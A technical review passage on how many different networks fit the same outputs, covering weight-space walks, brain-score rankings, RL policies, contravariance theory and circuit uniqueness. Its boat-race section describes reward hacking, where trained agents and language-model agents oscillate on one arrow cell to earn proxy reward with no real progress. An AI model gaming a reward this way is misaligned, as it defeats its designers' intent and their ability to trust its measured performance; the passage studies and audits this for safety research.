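| ViT-S | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 | New images |

Steering one network can change its score by more than the gap between the best and worst of seven architectures, which was about 0.074 in the same calculation. The walks changed how well the models predicted activity in IT, but barely affected their predictions for V1, V2 and V4, three earlier areas of the visual system.

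The leaderboard model's range of 0.101 overstates the effect, because steering can fit peculiarities of the images and sites it uses. On new images and sites, the range was 0.039, about half of the spread across architectures. This smaller range is the fairer one for judging whether a model resembles IT in general. The ViT-S range of 0.081 is a stronger result than the 0.101 because it comes from new images.

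### What this means for rankings

Researchers often use Brain-Score to study which architectures or training objectives lead to brain-like representations. Suppose model A scores 0.68 and model B scores 0.65. If either model's score could change by 0.04 while its outputs stayed almost the same, the difference of 0.03 doesn't show that A's architecture is better suited to modelling the brain. The difference may depend on which of many nearly equivalent solutions each training run happened to reach.

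Scores may vary less in ordinary training than in the walks, however, because the walks used the monkey recordings to push a network toward extreme scores and ordinary training doesn't. If ten separately trained copies of A all scored between 0.675 and 0.685, and ten copies of B between 0.645 and 0.655, the ranking would be reliable as a claim about training, but it wouldn't show that A's architecture or task requires a higher score. To compare architectures, researchers therefore need several training runs of each one and a gap between their scores that is large compared with the variation between runs.

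A single score can also obscure which parts of the brain a model resembles. The walks changed the score for IT but not for the other areas, so a model can rise in an IT ranking without resembling the rest of the visual system any better. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) uses the pattern of alignment across regions to show limits of current models.

Brain-like representations also appear to accompany good performance. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) followed models during training and found that their similarity to brain activity rose before their task performance did. For one image classifier, the correlation between the two during training was 0.98. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be necessary for high performance.

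The walks weaken this conclusion, because they changed the score by several hundredths while performance stayed nearly the same. Early in training, a network learns many useful things at once, so two measures can rise together without one depending on the other. But even the lowest score in the table, 0.546, is far above zero, so good object recognition may still require features that predict IT activity to some extent. A walk that tried to push the score to zero would be a better test.

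## Reinforcement-learning policies with equal reward and different behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses a series of actions and receives numerical rewards for them. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the total reward over one run, or episode, is its return. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average return, but very different sequences of actions can earn the same return.

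Two policies can therefore be equivalent in a strict or a loose sense. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) study strict equivalence, where policies take the same action in every situation they can reach but differ internally, for example in which inputs most affect their actions. Huang and colleagues used the loose sense, holding the return fixed while letting the actions change, so they searched for new strategies as well as new mechanisms.

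### Estimating return from recorded episodes

The only direct way to measure a new policy's return is to run it, which gives no gradient for choosing the next step of a walk. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the return from a buffer, a record of N actions that the anchor took and the states (situations) in which it took them. The estimate is

φ_R = (1/N)·Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)]·Aᵢ

π₀(a|s) is the anchor's probability of taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the new policy's. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better than usual the recorded action turned out, normalised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the anchor does. At the anchor, every ratio is 1 and the advantages average 0, so the estimate is 0, and the walk is designed to keep it there.

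The quantity that steers the walk is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the recorded states. In one state it is

Σ π₀(a|s)·log(π₀(a|s) / π(a|s))

with the sum running over the possible actions. For continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, Huang and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the two policies' average actions instead.

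Suppose there is only one state, with three possible actions:

| Action | Anchor's probability | New probability | Ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −2 |

For a buffer of ten actions with the anchor's proportions, the weighted advantages add up to 3.5 + 0.5 − 4 = 0. The estimated return is unchanged, although the policy now strongly favours left and the divergence is about 0.33. HNC uses its steered step to find weight changes of this kind.

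These walks hold only one estimated number fixed, whereas the earlier walks held every output score fixed. The estimate goes out of date as the policy changes, because it corrects for how often the new policy takes an action in the recorded states but not for how often it reaches those states. If going left leads to a corridor that the anchor rarely entered, the buffer contains little data about what happens there. Huang and colleagues therefore recorded new episodes with the current policy every three or five steps and recalculated the estimate and the flat directions. Each new buffer also resets the estimate to zero, so small losses of return could accumulate unnoticed. To check for this, they measured the policy's actual return every five steps by running it.

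### Following the edge of an odour plume

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, trained recurrent networks to act as simulated insects that find the source of a smell in moving air. The trained agents behaved much like real flying insects. They surged upwind when they detected the smell and swept back and forth across the wind (casting) when they lost it. This similarity might suggest that the task requires this strategy.

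Huang and colleagues ran a 30-step walk from one such agent, a network with 64 recurrent units. Early in the walk, the return and the success rate rose slightly above the anchor's. The policy the team chose to analyse moved to the plume's edge and followed it smoothly, whereas the anchor surged straight into the plume. Across 240 starting conditions, this policy cast less than the anchor and stayed farther from the centre of the plume.

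They then tested both policies in conditions that the agent had not met in training, again with 240 starts each.

| Condition | Anchor | Alternative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turns by 45 degrees during the episode | Sometimes finds the source | Finds it more than twice as often |
| Plume thinned to a tenth of its density | Never finds it | Sometimes finds it |
| Noisy wind | Never finds it | Sometimes finds it |

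So the training reward did not determine how well a policy performs in new conditions. But this result comes from one walk from one anchor. The anchor was not the best available policy even in ordinary wind, so part of the improvement may come from a generally better policy rather than from edge-following.

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained agents in wind that changed direction, and the agents seemed to track the local shape of the plume instead of the wind. This could explain why edge-following would help, since an edge is still a useful guide after the wind has turned. Testing this would require separating the effect of the strategy from the general improvement.

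By step 20, the success rate had collapsed in all four conditions, including ordinary wind. Using the estimate had not kept the walk among good policies, and the team learned this only by running the policy.

### A robot with a different gait

The second walk used Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The policy sets the torques of eight joints. The reward is forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus penalties for effort and contact forces. The anchor was a network with two layers of 256 units.

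After 19 steps the divergence reached 1.0, the limit Huang and colleagues had set, and the average return over 30 starting states was still at the anchor's level. When they instead changed the policy's weights in random directions, scaled to give the same divergence, the robot's return fell by more than half. HNC therefore preserved the return by choosing suitable directions, not by keeping the changes small.

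The alternative policy moves Ant's legs with different timing from the anchor. In both policies, one diagonal pair, the front-right and back-left legs, swings once per bounce of the body. In the other pair, the front-left leg swings faster than that in the anchor. In the alternative, the front-left leg swings more slowly than it does in the anchor, and the back-right leg swings faster.

The two policies also failed in different ways, which comparing their average returns would not show. The anchor walked in 25 of the 30 episodes, but it sometimes stood almost still for a whole episode. The alternative walked in 27, but it sometimes reared up too high, which ended the episode early. The returns of the two policies were uncorrelated across the starting states, so each did well from different starts.

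### The boat race

Leike, Martic and colleagues designed the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) to illustrate reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. The board, which *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prints in full, has eight open cells in a square ring. The middle cell on each side has an arrow that points clockwise. The agent gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 for every step.

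The designer wants the boat to circle the track clockwise. The true return is a hidden score, equal to the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counterclockwise moves. The visible reward is a proxy for it.

A boat that circles the track alternates between arrow cells, where it gains 3 − 1 = 2, and corners, where it loses 1. A boat that repeatedly enters an arrow cell and steps back to the corner it came from earns the same sequence of rewards, so the proxy reward doesn't favour either strategy. A policy can switch from circling to this exploit by changing its move at just one arrow cell, because the boat will then keep moving between that cell and the corner before it.

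Huang and colleagues trained ten networks of about 15,700 weights each on the true return, because a network trained on the proxy finds the exploit by itself. All ten learned to circle the track. The team then ran a 120-step walk from each network, holding the proxy return fixed while raising the divergence from the anchor. While recording the buffers, they made the policy act at random a quarter of the time. Without these random actions, the buffers would have contained very few backward steps, and the estimate could not have shown that stepping back carries no penalty.

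The divergence rose in every walk, and the endpoints formed two groups. At the three endpoints with the highest divergence, the boat moved on and off a single arrow cell and made no net progress.

The arithmetic shows that the proxy permits the exploit. The walks also show that a series of small weight changes can turn a network that circles the track into one that uses the exploit, with about the same proxy return. This refutes the claim that a policy must circle the track to earn the proxy reward.

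However, the boat race is an easy test of whether walks can discover loopholes. The exploit has been known since 2017, and there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign one of four moves to each of eight cells, so a computer could check them all. Even so, only three walks in ten found it. If each walk had an independent 30 percent chance of finding the exploit, the probability that at least one of five walks would find it is about 83 percent.

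### Would training find the exploit?

The walks are no evidence about which policies training would reach, so we need experiments that train on the proxy. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to move back and forth.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found the same in language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, which received the board as text. Before training, the models played badly and showed no such gap between the proxy and the true return. After training, the two largest earned a proxy return of about 22 and a true return near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned a proxy return of 24 and a true return of 48. The two strategies earn almost the same proxy return, although one completes laps as the designer wanted and the other makes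 no progress.

This is good evidence about training from those starting points. Çağatan and Zhao explain that their models discovered the back-and-forth move at once and never tried a full lap, so training could only reinforce what they had tried. The proxy would not favour a change in a policy that already circles the track, though random variation during training might still push it into the exploit. One could test this by continuing to train the ten anchors on the proxy and counting how many switch to the exploit.

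### Auditing a reward before using it

Huang and colleagues suggest using walks to audit reward specifications. A designer would start from a well-behaved policy, hold the written reward fixed, and examine the different behaviours the walks produce. If any of them is unacceptable, the designer would need to fix the reward.

The designer needs a well-behaved policy to start from. In the boat race, that policy was trained on the true return, but a designer who could write down the true return would not need a proxy. A policy trained to imitate human demonstrations might work instead.

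A walk at fixed return will also tend to miss exploits with a higher proxy return than the intended behaviour. Such exploits matter because, under the usual definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The boat race proxy is hackable in this sense, because a boat that circles the track and occasionally wastes a step earns slightly less proxy reward than the exploit and far more true return. Perfect circling does not show this, since it ties with the exploit on the proxy. To look for exploits with a higher proxy return, one could let the return rise during a walk and forbid only a fall, though ordinary training on the proxy also searches for them.

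Someone must then recognise the bad behaviour. This is easy when a boat moves back and forth, but it can be very hard when policies rarely behave differently. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 policies earn the same return, and each acts unusually on a different one of 1,000 branches. An auditor must check at least 899 states to identify the policy with 90 percent probability. The difficulty disappears if each check reveals a lot about the policy.

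Walks are poorly suited to finding such rare behaviour because the steering objective averages over the recorded states. A large change in a state that makes up one thousandth of the buffer adds very little to the average, so the walk will usually move towards changes that appear most of the time.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one policy to exploit a learned reward model and a second network to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The policy is trained to find responses that earn unusually high rewards, so this method could find exploits that a walk at fixed return would miss.

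As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run a walk on a reward whose loopholes the researchers did not already know. A fair trial could use an environment like the one in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), where the proxy deliberately differs from the true objective. One team would build in the loophole, and another would search for it without knowing what it was. If the searchers found nothing, the reward could still be faulty, since seven of the ten boat race walks missed an exploit that required changing only one move.

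## Whether larger networks and harder tasks leave less freedom

The flip-flop and the boat race are easy tasks for the networks that performed them, which may explain why walks found so many alternative solutions. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, describe a contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike those solutions are likely to be.

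### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. The solutions of A are then a subset of the solutions of B, so they acknowledge that their principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions is a tautology. For example, far more networks can tell two simple shapes apart than can sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They therefore advise neuroscientists to train their models on hard, realistic tasks. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they expect solutions to be similar only in features that matter for the function.

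But a smaller set of solutions can still contain networks that differ from each other just as much. The two-weight network's output has the same sign as its input whenever w1·w2 > 0, but is double its input only when w1·w2 = 2. Doubling is the harder task by the definition above, and its solutions form a curve rather than a region. w1 can still be any number except zero, so the hidden activity can vary as much as it can in the sign task.

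### Theorems about minimal networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle that does concern similarity. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns the inputs to one network's units into the inputs to the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, apart from scale.

A ReLU unit counts as used if it switches on or off somewhere among the task's inputs and has a nonzero outgoing weight. Let m be the smallest number of used units a layer needs to support a chosen level of performance. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of the task's difficulty. They prove that if two networks perform this well and are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, at least a fraction m/d of the first layer's d units match one to one. For example, if m is 80 and the layer has 100 units, at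 least 80 match. The units match because a ReLU's output bends where the unit switches on, and a linear map can't remove the bend.

Their second theorem explains why networks might be aligned at many layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume. The theorem requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant.

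The function 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1) shows why minimality matters. Its graph bends at 0 and at 1, so a network that computes it with only two ReLUs must have one unit that switches on at each point. Only the order and scale of the units are free. Adding a third unit again allows duplicates and units that contribute nothing to the output, which restores the freedom to change the hidden activity.

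For real networks, which match only approximately, the guaranteed fraction of matching units is

1 − e²·∏L² / ((1 − θ)²·d)

Here e is the mismatch at the late layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and each L is an upper limit on how much the mismatch can grow when traced back through one layer. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these limits for real networks. If L were 2 at each of ten layers, the factor ∏L² would be about a million, so even a small mismatch could make the guarantee useless.

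It is also unclear how close trained networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often moderate or high, since larger models keep improving and so seem to use their extra units. They suggest checking this by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones. The flip-flop network gives a rough check, although the theorems don't directly cover its recurrent design. A walk led to a version that needed only 11 of its 64 units, so m/d was at most about 17 percent at that level of error. Yet regressions could predict one flip-flop network's activity almost perfectly from the activity of another trained separately. Minimality can't explain that agreement, so training is the more likely cause.

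The vision transformer walks don't contradict the theorems, because uneven stretching can lower CKA while preserving weak alignment. The theorems concern networks that solve the same task, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends to networks trained on different kinds of data.

### Flat directions in 75 image classifiers

Huang and colleagues measured how much freedom remains near a trained network as the network grows or the task gets harder. They trained small convolutional classifiers of five widths on the first 7, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with three random seeds for each combination. Tasks with more classes are harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, because a network that sorts all 100 classes can also sort the first seven if its other outputs are ignored. Every network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training images, and 512 of those images formed the probe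 set.

Their first measure is the effective null fraction, the share of directions in weight space that are approximately flat. They call a direction flat if a step of 1 percent of the weights' overall size, ‖θ‖, raises the function-matching loss by at most 0.05. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a step of length s raises the loss by about ½λs², so the condition is

½·λ·(0.01·‖θ‖)² ≤ 0.05, or λ ≤ 1,000/‖θ‖²

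The effective null fraction is the number of eigenvalues that meet this condition, divided by the number of weights. It rose with network width and fell with the number of classes, but remained large even for the smallest network on the hardest task.

Comparing the number of parameters with the number of outputs predicts much of this pattern. With 512 images and C classes, the Jacobian has 512·C rows, so a network with P parameters has at least P − 512·C independent directions that are exactly flat to first order.

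| Width | Classes | Weights | Output scores on the probe set | Flat directions guaranteed by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 75,703 | 3,584 | 95.3% |
| 16 | 100 | 81,748 | 51,200 | 37.4% |
| 96 | 7 | 2,673,703 | 3,584 | 99.9% |
| 96 | 100 | 2,709,508 | 51,200 | 98.1% |

These minimums already rise with width and fall with the number of classes, so the trend in the null fraction is weak evidence that harder tasks restrict networks in any way other than by adding outputs to preserve.

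The second measure, normalised curvature, corrects for the number of outputs:

dᵀHd / (nC)

Here d is a unit vector along a direction the walk follows, H is the Hessian, and n is the number of probe images. At the anchor, this quantity is the average squared rate at which an output changes along d. If it is 0.01, a step of length 0.1 changes a typical output by about 0.01.

Normalised curvature generally rose with the number of classes and fell with network width. Harder tasks thus still left many flat directions, but the ones the walks followed were less flat. Huang and colleagues suggest that this increase in curvature might help explain why low-loss regions seem to separate on harder tasks.

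This is better evidence for contravariance than the null fraction, but it also depends on the flatness cutoff, which the walks set at one millionth of the largest eigenvalue. If harder tasks raise the largest eigenvalue, the cutoff rises with it and admits stiffer directions. The trends held at all four relative cutoffs tested, but those cutoffs all scale with the largest eigenvalue, so they don't rule out this effect. The harder tasks also had more training data, because they had more classes and each class contributed 300 images.

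### Why the amount of freedom depends on the threshold

The flip-flop network's eigenvalues decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the number of flat directions depends on the threshold.

| Flatness threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions out of 4,611 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,896 | 62.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,145 | 89.9% |
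| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% |

The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², needs no threshold and is about 23 for this network, but the largest eigenvalues dominate it. For example, one eigenvalue of 100 and a thousand of 0.01 give a ratio of only 1.2, although all 1,001 directions affect the outputs. So although a few directions account for most of the curvature in this network, the other 4,588 are not necessarily free.

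### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings can give the same function, measures freedom by volume instead. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the neighbourhood of one trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

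V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ (not an eigenvalue here) is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so a lower coefficient means more freedom.

For the loss w1² + w2², the acceptable weights form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. For the two-weight network, they form a strip along the curve w1·w2 = 2. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½.

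In both cases λ is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) explains that this holds when the loss is locally a sum of squares, but not in general. The loss 3x² + y⁴ has only one curved direction, but its λ is ½ + ¼ = ¾, because moving along y still raises the loss. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proved that the number of curved directions is never more than 2λ. Counting the Hessian eigenvalues that are exactly zero can therefore overstate a network's freedom but never understate it.

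Unlike the eigenvalues, the coefficient also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. In the two-weight network, the nonzero eigenvalue is 5 at (1, 2) and 16.25 at (4, 0.5), but λ is ½ at both points.

However, the coefficient needs no threshold only because it is defined in the limit as ε shrinks to zero, so it counts only exact equivalence. Bushnaq and colleagues want to treat nearly identical functions as equivalent, so they calculate the exponent at a chosen ε. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the exponent is about ¼ when ε is well above 0.0001 and about ½ when ε is well below it. They leave open how to choose ε in general. As in HNC, they also replace the task loss with one that compares outputs with the original network's.

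Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead take noisy training steps while pulling the weights back toward the trained ones, and estimate

λ ≈ (n/log n)·(average loss during these steps − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and an average rise of 0.1, the estimate is about 462. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, although most of the networks had a training loss near zero. So how one trains a network affects how much freedom there is around the solution it reaches.

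### Agreement between 3,400 recurrent networks

A separate question is whether training runs agree more on harder tasks. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks from different random starts in each condition and stopped each at about the same error. They then measured how much the networks differed in three ways:

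- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the networks' losses on trials twice as long as in training, or with twice the delay.
- **Dynamics:** the average DSA distance between pairs of networks.
- **Weights:** the distance between two recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

| Change | Differences in behaviour | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights |
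|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Stronger feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding channels (up to 32 bits in the flip-flop), lengthening the delay, or requiring an additional output. They also used a single setting to control the strength of feature learning, in which a network reshapes its hidden activity during training instead of relying mostly on its random starting features. They suspect that feature learning increased differences in behaviour because the networks overfitted the training conditions.

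The results for dynamics support contravariance as a claim about the solutions that training finds. All the networks came from ordinary training, so the results don't show that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

The results for weights are harder to interpret. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but the distance measure counts the two versions as different. Larger weights make such differences larger, and on harder tasks the weights moved farther from their starting values. Weight distances could therefore grow even if the mechanisms did not become more varied.

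The comparison across sizes has another problem, because Huang, Singh and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights, which is n² for n units. If matching weights always differed by the same typical amount, the distance would grow in proportion to n, so the score would fall as 1/n. This scaling doesn't affect the finding that larger networks had more similar dynamics, but that finding depends on holding feature learning constant. Simply widening a standard network often weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics differ more.

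### How more solutions can mean more agreement

Larger networks can have more solutions nearby and still agree more after separate training runs, because training doesn't sample the solutions evenly. Coin tosses behave similarly. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points. A thousand tosses have about 10³⁰¹, but the share typically differs by only 1.6 points. Someone who chose each result could still produce all heads, much as a steered walk can reach a network that training almost never produces.

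Many properties of a network are sums over its units, so random differences between units can average out. Training may also be more strongly biased toward some solutions in larger networks. Huang and colleagues favour this explanation and link it to Huh and colleagues' proposal that larger models are more biased toward simple solutions.

Singular learning theory offers a possible reason for such a preference. A learner that follows Bayes' rule gives more probability to settings of the weights that fit the data better. Among regions with the same loss, it eventually gives the most probability to those with a lower learning coefficient. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is still a central open question.

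The evidence for more solutions comes from image classifiers, while the evidence for closer agreement comes from recurrent networks on other tasks. A direct test would measure both in the same networks. The image classifiers would be a good place to start, but three seeds per combination give only three pairs to compare. The test would therefore need many more training runs.

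## Circuit explanations: what changes with the weights and what was never unique

A network's flat directions show how freely its weights can move, but researchers who interpret language models usually make claims about which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the main parts are attention heads, which pass information between words, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each word separately. A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that leads from the input to the output.

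The most studied example is indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Ben arrived, Ann handed the key to", a language model should continue with "Ben". Many researchers have looked for the circuit that does this in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

### Two units that do the same job

A circuit can fail to be unique in two ways, and a very small network shows both. The network's input x is 0 or 1, and two hidden units, A and B, each copy x. The output score is a·A + b·B, and the answer is yes if the score is above ½.

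Suppose the anchor has a = b = 1, so the score is 2x. If we switch off only A or only B, the score is x and every answer is still right. So A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the network's answers, and looking for the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose between A and B.

A walk adds the second kind of non-uniqueness. The score stays the same as long as a + b = 2, but the circuits change:

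| Weights (a, b) | Full score | A alone is enough | B alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2x | Yes | Yes |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 2x | Yes | No |
| (0.2, 1.8) | 2x | No | Yes |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar example and shows that interventions can resolve the first kind. If we force A to 1 while x is 0, the full anchor outputs yes, but the circuit with only B outputs no because it doesn't contain A. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the two-unit circuit describes the anchor fully.

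### How researchers test a circuit

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the two usual tests of a circuit. The circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and necessary if removing it worsens performance. To test sufficiency, researchers switch off or replace everything outside the circuit and count how often the answers match the full network's.

The effect of removing a neuron's activity depends on what replaces it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons that affected a small language model's answers about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing their activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needs these neurons, but there is no evidence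 that they carry information about any particular capital.

A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which connections stay on during the test. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every connection that leaves a selected part. Keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

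### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tried both of the strategies that researchers use on larger networks:

- **Where, then what:** find every circuit that gives all the right answers on its own, then label each of its units with a logic gate that fits the unit's activity.
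- **What, then where:** start with an algorithm, written as a combination of logic gates, and look for units that play the role of its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, copy those units' activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The first strategy yielded 85 perfect circuits, with 45,543 interpretations in total. The second was tried with only two algorithms and yielded 159 ways to place them in the network that passed the copying test every time, including at least one for each algorithm.

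As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Any of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a circuit for the full network.

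Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the final gate. With inputs p and q, that gate is "not p" in one interpretation and "q and not p" in the other. The two gates give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, which never happens on the task's inputs. We could rule out one of the two interpretations by forcing both values to 0, much as forcing A to 1 ruled out a circuit above. But the 159 placements had already passed a test based on interventions, so stricter testing may rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

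*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, looks for conditions that make a circuit unique. It also trains small networks on logic tasks. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks produced more redundant ones. Methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. This fits the results of Méloux and colleagues and suggests that penalising unnecessary weights during training is not a reliable way to get a single explanation.

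### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 without changing its weights. They used gradient descent to choose a small set of connections that could identify the indirect object with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence.

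Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports the task through several mechanisms at once, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the network was right only 46 percent of the time, although it still contained about 93 percent of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is off. In the latter case, the second circuit would show that GPT-2's weights can be made to do the task this way, but not that GPT-2 normally does. The test is also lenient, because guessing between two names is right half the time.

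Different circuits for the same task may also be samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, even when repeated searches used the same group of words, but those found with one group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team ran their tests on small transformers trained on a task with two rules that used different parts of the network, and the tests detected the difference.

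*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite when it varied seven choices an analyst has to make. The resulting circuits could not replace one another. A small overlap between two circuits therefore doesn't show whether they work differently, so researchers need to test whether each can replace the other.

Yavuz ran a more exhaustive test on 12 neurons at a time. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the neurons' activity from the first step made a model prefer "France" to "Paris". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups that shared no neurons could each cause the switch.

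### The clock and the pizza

Networks with different weights can also differ in how they compute an answer. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers and concluded that they used two different algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle.

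The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. Adding the angles requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle at 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. This method needs only absolute values, which a network can build from ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). But it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The networks therefore use several circles that arrange the numbers differently. One pizza network was right 32.8 percent of the time with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

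For a candidate answer c, each circle contributes a score proportional to

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor makes a pizza network less confident when its inputs are far apart. Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, but their scores differ. A walk that held all of a clock network's scores fixed could therefore not turn it into a pizza network.

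Zhong and colleagues then varied how much each network could use learned attention instead of a fixed pattern. Networks tended towards the clock when they had more learned attention and towards the pizza when they had less. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to the clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

Later work disputes that these are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one method related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Because 59 is prime, a network can't divide the problem up exactly, so each group of units narrows the answer to an approximate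 set of numbers. The right answer is the number that fits all the sets best.

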